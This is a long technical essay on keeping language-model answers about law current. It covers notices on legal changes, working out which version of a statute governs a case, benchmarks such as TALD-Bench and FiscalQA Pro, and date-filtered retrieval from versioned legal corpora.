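The most detailed notice concerns US export controls. Anthropic suspended access to two models on 12 June 2026 to comply with the controls, and restored it on 1 July, after the government had lifted them. The notice is about 140 words long, gives the dates and links to the company's statement. In it, Anthropic instructs the model to confirm the events if a user asks, and to look for newer information when it can search. Anthropic also tells the model that it knows of these events "only from this notice". This may reduce the kind of disbelief that Gemini 3 showed, because it gives the model a reason for not remembering the events.

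Willison (2026) quoted this notice on 9 August, and Anthropic was still using the same wording in November. The notice remains accurate because it gives full dates. Elsewhere in the November prompt, Anthropic still calls its practice of passing some Fable queries to Opus 5 "very recent", although Fable 5 launched with such safeguards in June.

Companies that build their own products on Claude don't receive any of these notices. Anthropic's *System prompts* page says the published prompts don't apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. It also says that chats with web search use other versions, which Anthropic doesn't publish. Anthropic doesn't provide test results with the published prompts, so they show what a careful developer considers worth including, but not how well it works.

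### Writing a notice

A notice about a legal rule should have five parts, based on the errors described so far rather than on an experiment comparing different notices.

1. **The rule.** Name the statute and section, and include the words that users are likely to use, such as "objection" and "email" for section 574b.
2. **The old position.** Describe it and mark it as out of date, so that the model can recognise the answer it would otherwise give.
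3. **The new position.** Give the result as well as the wording. For section 574b, explain that text form includes an email.
4. **The start date.** Write the full date, and make clear whether the change is a proposal, an adopted law or already in force.
5. **The transitional rule.** Explain who remains under the old version. If nobody does, write that too, because the model might otherwise invent an exception.

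The operator should also record the official source and the date of the last check.

Some evidence suggests that supplying the new position works. Phan and Nguyen gave passages about the new map to seven small models that did not know of the reform, which then answered 71% to 98% of the questions correctly. When these models received old and new passages together, 14% to 30% of their answers were outdated, and adding dates to the passages barely helped. In the five models that knew of the reform, at most 5% of answers were outdated. Including the old position in the notice could therefore lead a small model to give outdated answers, so operators of small models should test the notice with and without the old position.

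The researchers supplied these passages with each question. A date works less well in the system prompt than in the question, and the same might be true of a notice. If the model ignores a notice in the system prompt, the operator can use software to place it next to the questions it concerns.

### A worked example with a postponed start date

The EU's AI Act is a good subject for a notice because lawmakers postponed part of it shortly before it was due to apply. The Act imposes duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as tools for selecting job applicants. Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, a date repeated in years of commentary. The table shows what a correct notice would have contained at each stage of the postponement.

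| Date | Event | What the notice should contain |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | The European Commission proposes a delay | The proposal is not law, and the start date is still 2 August 2026 |
| May 2026 | Negotiators for Parliament and the member states agree on the delay | The agreement still needs formal approval, and the date has not changed |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council, which represents the member states, adopts the delay | Lawmakers have adopted the change, but it is not yet in force |
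| 24 July 2026 | The Official Journal publishes the amending regulation | The new dates become law on 27 July |
| 27 July 2026 | The regulation enters into force | The new dates apply |

An operator who relied on headlines would have updated the notice too early. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* covers the Commission's proposal and mentions that the member states and Parliament still had to approve it. They still had not formally done so in May, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*. The Council voted in June (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before the original duties would have begun to apply.

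The training data of a model with a June 2026 cutoff, such as Claude Fable 5.1, could include the agreement but not the final regulation. The notice below describes the law as of 5 December 2026. Most of its details come from The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The date of the newest prohibitions comes from *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

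| Part | Text of the notice |
|---|---|
| Rule | EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3: requirements and duties for high-risk AI systems. |
| Old position, no longer valid | The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. |
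| New position | The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. |
| Start date and status | Regulation 2026/1744 made this change. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. |
| Transitional rule | A system that is on the market or in use before its date comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate rule, which you must look up. |
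| Not postponed | Prohibited practices (since 2 February 2025, with additions since 2 December 2026), duties for general-purpose models (since 2 August 2025) and transparency duties (since 2 August 2026). |
| Last check | 5 December 2026. Search for later changes if you can. |

The row on what lawmakers did not postpone was added to the five parts. The Legal 500 warns that describing the new regulation as a postponement is incomplete, since much of the Act already applies. A notice that the EU had "delayed the AI Act" could create a new error by leading a model to tell a company that it may ignore the transparency duties until 2027.

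A model could confuse the date the amending regulation took effect (27 July 2026) with the dates the high-risk duties begin (December 2027 at the earliest). A test should therefore include a question about a recruitment tool in early 2027, to which the right answer is that the high-risk duties don't apply yet, and another about a tool that a company first puts on the market in 2028. A third question could be about a chatbot in early 2027, to check that the model doesn't treat the transparency duties as postponed too.

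### Why notices do not scale

The AI Act notice takes about 200 words to describe one change to one statute. Germany's Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act has 74 articles. Even if each notice were only 140 words, the length of Anthropic's notice on export controls, one notice per article would add more than 10,000 words to every conversation. One per article would still be too few, because a single article can change several provisions.

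Describing the Vietnamese reform would take even more space. A complete list of which old ward became which new one has 10,566 entries. At roughly 20 tokens per entry, the list would take more than 200,000 tokens, and a user who asks about one address needs only one entry. The operator would also have to keep the list up to date. Between April and September 2026, Vietnam turned three provinces into centrally run cities and changed the status of 22 communes.

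Nearly all of this text would be irrelevant to any one question. The operator would pay to process every notice each time, and the results from Vietnam suggest that mentioning changes can make answers about unchanged rules worse.

Notices therefore suit a short list of changes that many users ask about and where an outdated answer could seriously harm them, such as a new filing deadline or a company's revised leave policy. The operator should not delete a notice merely because a new model has a later training cutoff, since a model can learn a new rule and still answer with the old one. It is safer to test the new model first with plain questions and no notice, and to delete the notice only if the model applies the new rule.

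When the list of notices grows too long for the system prompt, software can select the ones that match each question. This is already a simple form of retrieval, so the operator may do better to give the model the current text of the law instead.

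## Deciding which version of a law governs the case

Giving a model the current text of a law prevents many outdated answers, but it can also lead the model to wrongly apply an amendment to events that happened before the amendment.

Prior and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic stop. On 3 March 2017, a German police officer stops a driver who smells strongly of alcohol and slurs his speech, and orders a doctor to take a blood sample. A judge is on duty at the local court, but the officer deliberately does not ask the judge, believing that the police can decide this themselves. At the time, section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure left the decision to a judge unless waiting for one would endanger the investigation. Waiting posed no such danger here, so the order was unlawful.

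A new version of the section took effect on 24 August 2017. It allows the police to order a blood sample themselves when they suspect certain traffic offences, including drink-driving. The officer's order would be lawful under the current text, so a model that relies only on the current law will get the case wrong.

### One blood sample, several answers

The law in force on the date of the traffic stop determines whether the order was lawful, but German courts have applied the new section 81a to older blood samples when deciding a different question.

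In November 2017, a court in Rostock applied a new rule on blood tests to a test done under the old one. The police had taken a driver's blood in December 2016 without a judge's order. She had agreed at first, but her consent was doubtful because she kept pulling her arm away out of fear of needles. She argued that the court could not use the result as evidence. The court did not decide whether the police had broken the old rule, because changes to procedural law apply immediately to pending cases unless the legislature provides otherwise, and here it had not.

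In *Geltung des Rückwirkungsverbots bei Verfahrensverstößen*, a commentary on the decision, Putzke and Putzke discuss the serious objection that the state needs a legal basis before it takes someone's blood by force, and that applying the new rule excuses a breach after the fact. They still agree with the court, because the ban on retroactive criminal law is there to let people know in advance what is punishable, and the rules on ordering blood samples don't determine that. IWW's *Wegfall des Richtervorbehalts* reports the same outcome for decisions to withdraw a driving licence.

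The officer's own criminal liability depends on yet another rule. If criminal law changes between an act and the decision on it, German courts apply the mildest version. In *2 BvR 2630/18* (2019), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) considered a blood sample that an officer had ordered in April 2017 without trying to reach a judge. The driver, who had admitted smoking cannabis, wanted the officer prosecuted for bodily harm, but a lower court refused. Under the newer rules the officer needed no judge, and the Constitutional Court found no constitutional fault in this result. The authorities had meanwhile dropped the case against the driver because they considered the officer's arbitrary conduct a serious procedural breach.

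| Question about a blood sample taken before 24 August 2017 | Version that applies | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was the police order lawful when the officer gave it? | Old | No, if a judge was available |
| Can a criminal court use the result in a case that was still pending on that date? | New | Yes |
| Can an authority rely on the result to withdraw a driving licence after that date? | New | Yes |
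| Can a court punish the officer for bodily harm? | The milder one, here the new | No |

A model instructed to apply the law in force at the time of the events would therefore answer the first question correctly but could get the other three wrong. The model has to identify what the user is asking before it can choose a date.

### Finding the governing date

The steps below combine the German cases with Chinese and Korean rules on changes in the law.

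1. Split the dispute into separate legal questions, because each can have its own governing date.
2. For each question, find the event that the law treats as decisive, such as sending a notice or suffering damage, and record its date. If the user has not given the date, ask for it.
3. Find the version in force on that date, and check that it already applied to events of that kind.
4. Read the transitional rules in the amending act, which may keep some people under the old law.
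5. Look for exceptions that apply the new law to earlier events.
6. If the events continued after the change, check whether the law divides them at that date or puts them all under one version.

For the tenant who objected by email, the date of the objection determines which version of the law applies, not the date the tenant signed the lease or received the notice.

Other cases are harder, and the decisive event can differ between legal systems. China's Civil Code replaced a group of older statutes on 1 January 2021, and the Supreme People's Court issued 28 articles on which law applies to which cases. *Einige Bestimmungen des Obersten Volksgerichts zur zeitlichen Wirkung* (Oberstes Volksgericht, 2022) contains them in Chinese and German. If someone committed a wrongful act before 2021 but the damage appeared afterwards, the Code applies. In the German case of the negligent auditor, by contrast,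 the limit on liability depends on the date of the faulty audit opinion, even though the company lost the money later.

The third step is necessary because a law can be in force before it applies to anyone. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (2025) gives the example of a tax statute that is in force in October but applies only to taxable events from the following January. Software that picks the latest document dated before the question would apply the new statute too early.

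### How much transitional rules matter

A study of South Korean company law measures the effect of ignoring transitional rules. On 1 January 2015, South Korea replaced the staff and capital limits in its definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise with revenue limits. A transitional rule let companies that had qualified under the old definition keep their status until 31 March 2018. A company over the new revenue limit in March 2017 could therefore still count as a small or medium-sized enterprise, although the main text of the law in force that day did not mention this exception.

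In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) turned the rules into a computer program and compared its results with the status that 1,677 listed companies disclosed in their annual reports. For the financial years 2015 to 2017, the program agreed with the companies 83% to 86% of the time without the transitional rule and 89% to 90% with it. Applying the 2025 revenue limits to the years 2015 to 2023 had a smaller effect, changing 3.5% of the decisions on company size.

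The rule's wording left open whether a company still over the limit in April 2018 could claim a further three-year grace period. Bae found no official answer. The two readings gave different results for 189 annual disclosures, and 130 of these matched the reading without a grace period. The disclosures show how companies understood the law, but a court could still decide otherwise.

Transitional rules are also easy to misread as current. The official Korean text keeps every past transitional rule at the end of the law, including the one that expired in 2018. A model that receives the whole document has to determine which rules still apply.

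### When new law applies to old events

Chinese courts by default apply the law in force when the events happened, but there are many exceptions, according to an English summary of the rules by Conventus Law (2021). If a contract from before 2021 was void under the old law but would be valid under the Code, the court applies the Code. If someone died before 2021 and left no other heirs, nieces and nephews can inherit under the Code unless the estate has already been settled.

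Some exceptions cannbe decided from dates alone. When the old law was silent, a court may use the Code to fill the gap, but not if this would clearly reduce a party's rights, add to their duties or defeat their reasonable expectations. The Code can also replace an older rule if it better protects people's lawful rights, though two lawyers could disagree about whether it does. If a case had a final judgment before 2021 and a court reopens it later, the Code does not apply.

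Contracts often continue through a change in the law. Suppose a supplier signs a five-year contract in 2019 and delivers faulty goods in 2020 and again in 2022. Under the Supreme People's Court's rules, the old law governs the dispute over the 2020 delivery, while the Code's chapters on performing contracts govern the dispute over the 2022 delivery. A model that picks a single version for the whole lawsuit will apply the wrong law to one of the deliveries.

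### Testing the choice on Chinese judgments

Huang and colleagues built TALD-Bench (Temporal Applicable-Law Determination) to test whether models can decide which version of a law governs a case. It contains 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of which cite the Civil Code and half the statutes it replaced. The model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and has to name the provisions that apply. The provisions the court cited count as the correct answer.

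The score divides the number of provisions that the model named in the right version by the number that the model, the court or both selected:

S = |{i : ŷᵢ = yᵢ ≠ −1}| / |{i : yᵢ ≠ −1 or ŷᵢ ≠ −1}|

Here yᵢ is the version of provision i that the court applied, ŷᵢ is the version the model selected, and −1 means the provision was not selected. Suppose the court applied the old versions of provisions A, B and C, and the model selected the old version of A, the new version of B and the old version of an irrelevant provision D. Only A matches, out of four provisions, so the score is 0.25. A model can therefore lose points by omitting a provision or adding an irrelevant one, even if it never selects the wrong version, and a score of 0.70 does not mean it got 70% of the cases right.

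Huang and colleagues tested nine models with reasoning enabled. The last column shows the effect of a short reminder, which is discussed below.

| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.237 | 0.416 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.730 | 0.148 | 0.330 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.843 | 0.135 | 0.474 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.800 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.746 | 0.092 | 0.394 |
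| GLM-4.7 | 0.787 | 0.080 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.798 | 0.028 | 0.386 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.765 | 0.020 | 0.350 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.820 | 0.014 | 0.113 |

Every model scored above 0.70 when the Code applied and below 0.25 when older law did. The researchers classified the errors, weighting each missed provision by 1/K in a case that required K provisions so that cases with many provisions would not dominate. Between 69% and 94% of the weighted errors, depending on the model, came from applying the Code to cases under older law. The opposite error made up at most 14%. These shares somewhat overstate the preference for new law, because the researchers also counted a model as choosing the new version when it cited both versions in an old-law case.

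Newer models do better, but they still score lower on old-law cases than on new-law cases. At its best setting for old-law cases, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.410 on them and 0.682 on new-law cases. At its highest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.323 on old-law cases and 0.717 on new-law cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 stayed below 0.10 on old-law cases at every setting. The tests did not include GPT-6 or the Claude Fable models.

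### Knowledge that models do not use

Missing information about the older statutes does not seem to be the main cause of the models' errors. When Huang and colleagues gave the models the text of a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or from an earlier statute, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time. The models also correctly answered more than 80% of 16 questions about when the Code applies. Both tests were much easier than a real case, because each question had only two options, so guessing would get half the answers right, and the 50 provisions in the first test came from a set chosen for major changes.

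More reasoning did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.014 and 0.026 on old-law cases at every level of effort, and Qwen3-30B scored far lower with reasoning (0.020) than without it (0.292). Huang and colleagues conclude that extra effort rarely improves the results, but their figures are a little more favourable, since reasoning raised the scores of four of the eight models with more than one setting. GPT-5.4 rose from 0.021 without reasoning to 0.237 at high effort, though none of the four exceeded 0.24.

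The researchers got much larger gains by adding a system prompt that reminded the model to pay attention to the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity. The prompt did not explain how to choose between versions, but it raised GPT-5.4's score at high effort from 0.237 to 0.416 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.135 to 0.474. A longer prompt that also summarised the rule against retroactivity and its exceptions helped some models further, but not all.

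The reminder worked best with reasoning enabled. Without reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2's score rose only from 0.013 to 0.028, and Qwen3-30B's fell. The reminder also made scores on old-law cases correlate more strongly with scores on three general reasoning tests. The rank correlations rose from 0.15–0.19 to 0.47–0.70, though they are based on only 10 to 13 combinations of model and setting.

To see what the reminder changed, the researchers measured *entropy* in four models whose weights are public. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible next token, and it is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. They averaged it over the places in each model's reasoning that mentioned a statute or its period of validity. Both entropy and accuracy were higher with the reminder in all four models. This is consistent with the idea that the reminder makes a model reconsider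 a version it would otherwise have accepted too quickly, but it does not prove that the uncertainty caused the better answers.

An operator can add such a reminder with almost no effort, but should test it on current law first. Huang and colleagues measured its effect only on old-law cases, so their results do not show whether it also makes models apply repealed statutes to recent events. Even with the reminder, no model in the table reached 0.50.

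The benchmark is also limited to one reform in one legal system. Each run used 100 cases of each kind, repeated with four random samples, although the gap between old-law and new-law results is far too large for sampling error to explain. The labels come from judges' citations, so they repeat any mistakes the judges made. A judge may also cite the Code only to support reasoning under the older law, which the Chinese rules permit. The basic prompt asked which provisions "should apply" without mentioning time, which may have led some models to answer about today's law.

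### Why models make both errors

These results seem to contradict the evidence that models keep applying old rules. Most models with knowledge of Vietnam's 2025 reform still gave the old province when the question mentioned neither a date nor the reform. In Chinese cases under older law, by contrast, models cited the newer Code.

One possible explanation is that a model defaults to the version of a law most familiar from its training, though none of these studies tested this directly. By the time developers trained the models in TALD-Bench, the Civil Code had been in force for several years, and courts and lawyers had written a great deal about it. Vietnam's new map was much more recent, and decades of text used the old addresses. This would also explain the errors on the Indian contract reform of 2018.

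The effect of reminders fits this explanation too. Naming the reform helped models give the new Vietnamese province, and mentioning when events happened helped them apply the old Chinese statutes. In both cases, the models had learned the less familiar version but often did not use it without a reminder.

Familiarity explains other evidence less well. It does not by itself explain why Qwen3-30B did much worse on old law with reasoning than without it, unless the two versions of the model learned from very different legal texts. Prior and colleagues found only mixed evidence of a preference for newer law in German cases. The Chinese and Vietnamese tests also differ in more than the age of the reform, since one uses long case descriptions and the other uses short questions about places. The two errors may have separate causes.

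A direct test would use a model whose training data is public. Researchers could choose a few hundred amended provisions, count how often the old and new versions of each appear in the data, and keep only those where the model can identify both. They would then write two cases for each provision, one dated before the change and one after. If familiarity determines the default, the model should tend to apply the more common version to both cases. If models default to newer law instead, most errors should come from applying the new version to the earlier case, even where the old version is far more common in the data.

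Counting texts would still show only a correlation, because often-quoted provisions may differ from others in ways that also affect the answers. To test whether repetition itself affects the answers, researchers could train copies of a small model on invented statutes, keeping the commencement dates the same and varying only how many times each version appears.

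## Retrieving the law in force on the right date

Once someone has worked out the governing date, software still has to find the text that was in force then. Ordinary retrieval selects text by subject and ignores when it was in force.

Article 219 of the French General Tax Code, which sets the standard rate of corporate income tax, shows the problem. Leaving aside special rates for some companies, the rate fell every year from 2019 to 2022:

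| Year | Standard rate |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 33⅓% |
| 2019 | 31% |
| 2020 | 28% |
| 2021 | 26.5% |
| From 2022 | 25% |

Suppose an accountant checking an old tax return asks a model for the 2018 rate. Cymbler and colleagues use this question to illustrate FiscalQA Pro, their benchmark on French tax law. The model answered 25% from memory, and again after reading the current version of article 219. It answered correctly after reading the 2018 version.

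### Why similar text is not enough

A retrieval system usually splits documents into passages and scores how well each passage matches the question. A keyword formula such as BM25 gives high scores to passages that share rare words with the question. The system can also compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The model then receives the few passages with the highest scores.

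Neither keyword search nor embedding search can tell the versions of article 219 apart. A keyword search for "article 219" matches every version. Successive versions often differ by a single rate or threshold, so their embeddings are almost identical. If the index contains only current law, as Cymbler and colleagues believe is true of most legal products, neither method can find the 2018 rate.

Similarity can even favour the wrong version. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), Hudson de Martim of the Brazilian Senate gives the example of asking whether Brazil's constitution included a right to housing in 1999. It did not, because an amendment added housing to the social rights in Article 6 only in 2000. But the question contains the word "housing", which appears only in the newer text, so a search will probably rank that text higher.

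In *TimelyRAG*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how well ordinary search finds the right version of a document. They had a language model invent laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service in successive versions, and write 12,000 questions about them in Korean. On the legal questions, four standard search methods placed a correct document among the first ten results only 28% to 30% of the time. The cause is that the wrong versions look almost the same as the right one, and this matters more than the exact figures, because real statutes may be easier to search than generated ones.

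### Building a versioned corpus

The remedy is a *versioned corpus*, a collection that holds every dated version of each provision. Together with a *date filter*, which admits only versions valid on the governing date, it works as follows:

1. Collect every version of each provision, with the dates on which it started and stopped being valid.
2. Extract the governing date from the question, or ask the user for it.
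3. Remove every version that was not valid on that date.
4. Search the remaining versions and rank the results.
5. Give the model the best results, with their dates.

The first step is easy where a government publishes old versions in a form that software can read. Légifrance, the official French service, has one request for an article's current text and another for its whole history. Cymbler and colleagues used the second to collect 32,436 versions of 8,076 tax articles, about four per article, though Article 81, on tax-exempt income, has 94. Akarajaradwong and colleagues' Thai corpus has a similar ratio, with 394,943 texts for 106,041 sections. An operator can therefore expect a versioned corpus to be roughly four times as large as one that holds only current law.

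Official dates need checking before they are used to filter laws. The French data includes 20 entries with placeholder dates, such as 22 February 2222. It also includes versions that never took effect because lawmakers changed them first. One article has a start date in 1938, although its code dates from the early 1980s. The record gives the date of an older decree that the article replaced.

A single pair of dates may not be enough, because a text can enter the official record, come into force and begin to apply to events on different dates. De Martim recommends recording all three separately. The date of entry into the official record is useful if an official correction arrives later, because it shows what the corpus contained when the model gave a disputed answer.

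Where nobody publishes old versions, the operator has to reconstruct them from the amending acts, which often state only the change, such as replacing *schriftlich* with *in Textform*. Language models can't yet do this safely. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a test in which models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. Each version builds on the previous one, so a mistake can carry into all later versions.

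Prior and colleagues used a simple program to recognise dates in the question. Other systems use a language model, which can turn "2017" into a range from 1 January to 31 December. A range is riskier than a single day because it can match two versions of the same law. For example, Germany's rule on blood samples changed on 24 August 2017, so a question that mentions only "2017" would retrieve both the old and new versions.

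The filter passes a version if its start date is on or before the governing date and it has either no end date or one on or after the governing date. For a French company whose fiscal year opened on 1 January 2020, only the version of article 219 with the 28% rate passes. If no version passes, the software should report that it has none for that date instead of using the current text.

Long articles cause problems in the last step. Cymbler and colleagues at first gave the models at most the first 6,000 characters of an article, which cut off the answer in a few cases. Supplying the full text made some answers worse because the models had too much irrelevant text to read. The team settled on up to 8,000 characters, made up of the beginning of the article and the passages closest to the question, and checked that the answer was always included.

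### Find the article first, or the date?

Prior and colleagues filter by date before they search, whereas Cymbler and colleagues search first. Their software finds the right article by searching three sample versions of each (the earliest, the latest and one from the middle), then looks up which version was valid on the date in the question. The near-identical wording of the versions does no harm, because the search only has to find the article, and the software then chooses the version entirely by date.

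Searching for the article first keeps the index small, but it depends on each article keeping the same identifier. When China moved its inheritance rules into the Civil Code in 2021, new articles with different numbers replaced the old ones. A system that finds the new article and then looks up its 2004 version will find nothing. Filtering by date first avoids this because the search then covers every text that was in force in 2004, whatever its number.

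### Ranking the results

A filtered corpus still contains thousands of provisions that were valid on the right day. LegalSearch-R1, a research system for Chinese law described by Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, ranks them with three searches: one for exact keywords and article numbers, one by embedding, and one with BM25. It combines the three rankings with a formula called *reciprocal rank fusion*:

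score(d) = Σ w_c / (K + r_c(d))

Here r_c(d) is the rank of provision d in search c, and w_c is the weight of that search, which is 3 for keywords, 2 for embeddings and 1 for BM25. K is 60, which keeps a first place in one search from outweighing everything else.

Suppose someone asks for the rate under article 219 for a fiscal year that opened in January 2020. After filtering, two candidates remain near the top: article 219 and article 197, which contains the personal income tax scale. The ranks below are invented.

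| Provision | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | BM25 rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 219 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3/61 + 2/65 + 1/63 = 0.0958 |
| Article 197 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3/66 + 2/61 + 1/61 = 0.0946 |

Article 219 ranks first because the question names it and exact matches have the highest weight. If all three searches had a weight of 1, article 197 would rank first, by 0.0479 to 0.0477.

The formula contains no dates. If the filter had failed to remove the 2019 version of article 219, that version might have ranked second, sixth and fourth and scored 0.0943, just below the correct version. A slightly different question could reverse the order and put the 31% rate first in the model's input.

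### Results on French tax law

Cymbler and colleagues asked eleven models 209 questions. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to smaller ones with downloadable weights. They counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right article and the exact figure for the date in the question.

| What the model received | Correct answers, average | Right version among the texts supplied |
|---|---|---|
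| Nothing | 3.0% | – |
| The right article, current text | 2.7% | 0% |
| The right article, version for the date | 99.1% | 100% |
| Results of a search of the versioned corpus | 98.3% | 99% |

The second and third rows use the same questions, articles and models. Changing only the version of the articles raised the score from 2.7% to 99.1%. Even the weakest model in the last row, Gemma 3 27B, scored 95.2%, so a model does not need to be very capable to read a figure from the right text.

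The way the team selected questions made the two low scores almost certain, so they don't estimate how often models get French tax law wrong. The team dropped every question that any of the models had answered correctly from memory in any of four attempts. It also dropped questions whose answer still appeared in the current text, except one it kept as a check. The team chose obscure amounts, such as tariffs for particular installations, because strong models often know well-known rates, such as those in article 219.

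The 98.3% also needs qualification. The question named the article in 175 of the 209 cases, which makes the search much easier. A tax lawyer may well do that, but an ordinary taxpayer usually won't. Every question also stated the relevant date, so the test did not measure whether software can work it out. And each answer is a single figure, whereas the German cases of Prior and colleagues require legal reasoning. Even with date-filtered retrieval, models got full marks for their reasoning on only 7% to 53% of those cases, depending on the model and question type.

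Talia, the company where Cymbler works, keeps the retriever private, so nobody else can rerun the search. Outsiders can still rescore the published answers. They can also repeat the comparison between current and dated text, using the corpus and code the team released for it.

### Training a model to search by date

A date filter is no use if the model searches without a date. Fan and colleagues tried to correct this by training LegalSearch-R1, a small model (Qwen2.5-7B) that can search the web, read web pages and search a versioned corpus of 16 Chinese statutes.

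Fan and colleagues first tested models' recall of old law by asking each model to recite an article as it stood at a given time, such as Article 46 of the Criminal Procedure Law in March 2004. The questions covered 13 amended versions from 2000 to 2025, and scores measured how many characters the recited and official texts shared in the same order. Scores peaked on versions from 2021 and 2022 and were lower for older and newer ones. The team attributes the peak to the models' training cutoffs. But at least one model, DeepSeek V3.2, came out in late 2025 and was presumably trained on later data, so the peak may instead reflect how much text existed about each version.

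LegalSearch-R1 was then trained on 3,584 questions from seven legal tasks. Each attempt received a reward of 1 if it followed the required format, which included a research plan, and gave a correct answer, and 0 otherwise. For recitation, an answer counted as correct if it scored at least 0.95 out of 1.

The model made eight attempts at each question, and the training software scored each one as (R − mean) / standard deviation, where R is the attempt's reward. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely, and a small bonus strengthens this effect at points where the model was uncertain.

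Although the reward has no explicit term for dates, the number of searches with a date rose from about 100 to more than 250 during training, presumably because dated searches found the right text more often. On the seven tasks, the finished model made 502 dated searches and other search models made between 97 and 227, but these totals also depend on how many searches each model made overall.

The table compares LegalSearch-R1 with the model it started from and with the best other system on each task. Each task had 128 test questions.

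| Task | Original model | LegalSearch-R1 | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recite a statute as of a date | 36.4 | 96.7 | 63.3 |
| Name the article that applies | 68.8 | 87.5 | 85.2 |
| Name the criminal charge | 40.6 | 62.5 | 60.9 |
| Answer knowledge questions | 35.9 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| Analyse a case | 31.3 | 46.1 | 54.7 |
| Advise a client | 14.8 | 35.2 | 43.0 |
| Predict the prison sentence | 9.4 | 13.3 | 20.3 |

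LegalSearch-R1 has a large lead in reciting statutes mainly because it could look up each article, while DeepSeek V3.2, which scored 63.3, had to answer from memory. LegalSearch-R1 leads by three questions on the next task and two on the one after that, and it trails on the other four. Without the recitation task, it averages 49.1 and DeepSeek, a far larger model, averages 48.4.

To measure what the corpus contributed, Fan and colleagues trained a second version that could only use the web. Its average reward at the end of training was 0.469, compared with 0.561 for the version with the corpus. Recitation made up one seventh of the training questions, so better recitation alone could raise the average by up to 0.14. That could account for the whole difference, so the experiment doesn't show that the corpus improved legal reasoning.

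### When a date filter makes things worse

The German and French tests both favour strict filtering, but their questions state the date clearly. Nam and colleagues included harder questions. Some only imply a date, and others concern people who remain under an old rule, such as students who enrolled before new graduation requirements took effect. The scores below are for a BM25 search and range from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the right documents appear nearer the top.

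| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No use of dates | 0.209 |
| Strict filter, dates found by fixed rules | 0.168 |
| TimelyRAG, which ranks by text and date | 0.282 |
| Strict filter, correct dates supplied | 0.332 |

Strict filtering was therefore the best method when the dates were right, but worse than no filtering when software had to find the dates with fixed rules. This is probably because a filter with the wrong date removes the correct document, and no later step can recover it.

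TimelyRAG scores every document and never removes one. The score is (1 − α)S + αT, where S measures how well the text matches, T measures how well the dates match, and α is larger when the question contains a precise date. T is exp(−γz), where γ sets how heavily to penalise a mismatch and z ranges from 0 (the candidate closest in time) to 1 (the furthest).

With this method, a recently lapsed law can score almost as high as the one in force, even though it no longer applies. The tenant's email of 20 February 2025 came 51 days after the old section 574b lapsed. If another candidate lapsed 20 years earlier, z for the old section is only about 0.007. With γ = 1, and counting only the distance from each version's period of validity, T is 0.993 for the old section and 1 for the new one. A slightly better match in wording could cancel that difference.

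A strict filter is better when the user has given or confirmed an exact date. If the date is missing or doubtful, the software can ask for it. If it can't ask, it can retrieve the versions of the law from before and after the change and show the user how the answer depends on the date.

### Open web or curated corpus?

A web search covers every field of law and needs no maintenance by the operator. But a page's publication date doesn't show when the rule it describes was in force, so software cannot filter web pages by date as it filters statutes. Prior and colleagues found web search less reliable than filtered retrieval, especially for older cases. Fan and colleagues add that web results often cut provisions short or mix them with commentary.

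A disputed inheritance shows how web search and corpus search can work together. A couple who both died in 2004 left a notarised will from 2002 and a conflicting audio recording from 2004. The inheritance law of the time did not allow a recording to override a notarised will, but under the Civil Code the latest will counts. LegalSearch-R1 first searched the web and found that the rule had changed in 2021. It then searched the corpus for "2004 notarized will", found the old article and applied it.

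Fan and colleagues write that the date filter returned the old law instead of the Civil Code. But the results logged in their appendix include an article of the Code, marked as effective from 2021. The filter evidently let through a text it should have excluded, and the model chose correctly between the two. This is a good reason to show the dates next to each text even after filtering by date.

A curated corpus also has gaps. The one in LegalSearch-R1 includes only 16 statutes and no court decisions, and someone has to add each new amendment. A system can sensibly take the wording of a rule from the corpus and search the web for commentary, subjects the corpus doesn't cover, and signs that a rule has changed.

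### Where dated statutes are available

The work required for a versioned corpus depends largely on the country. Cymbler and colleagues list Switzerland, Belgium and Luxembourg, along with France, as countries that publish statutes with dates of validity. The Canadian dates in the table come from the Department of Justice Canada's *Consolidated federal Acts and regulations* (2019), and the New Zealand entry comes from the developer page of New Zealand Legislation, the government's law website.

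| Country | What software can obtain | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| France | Full history of each article through Légifrance | Some dates are placeholders |
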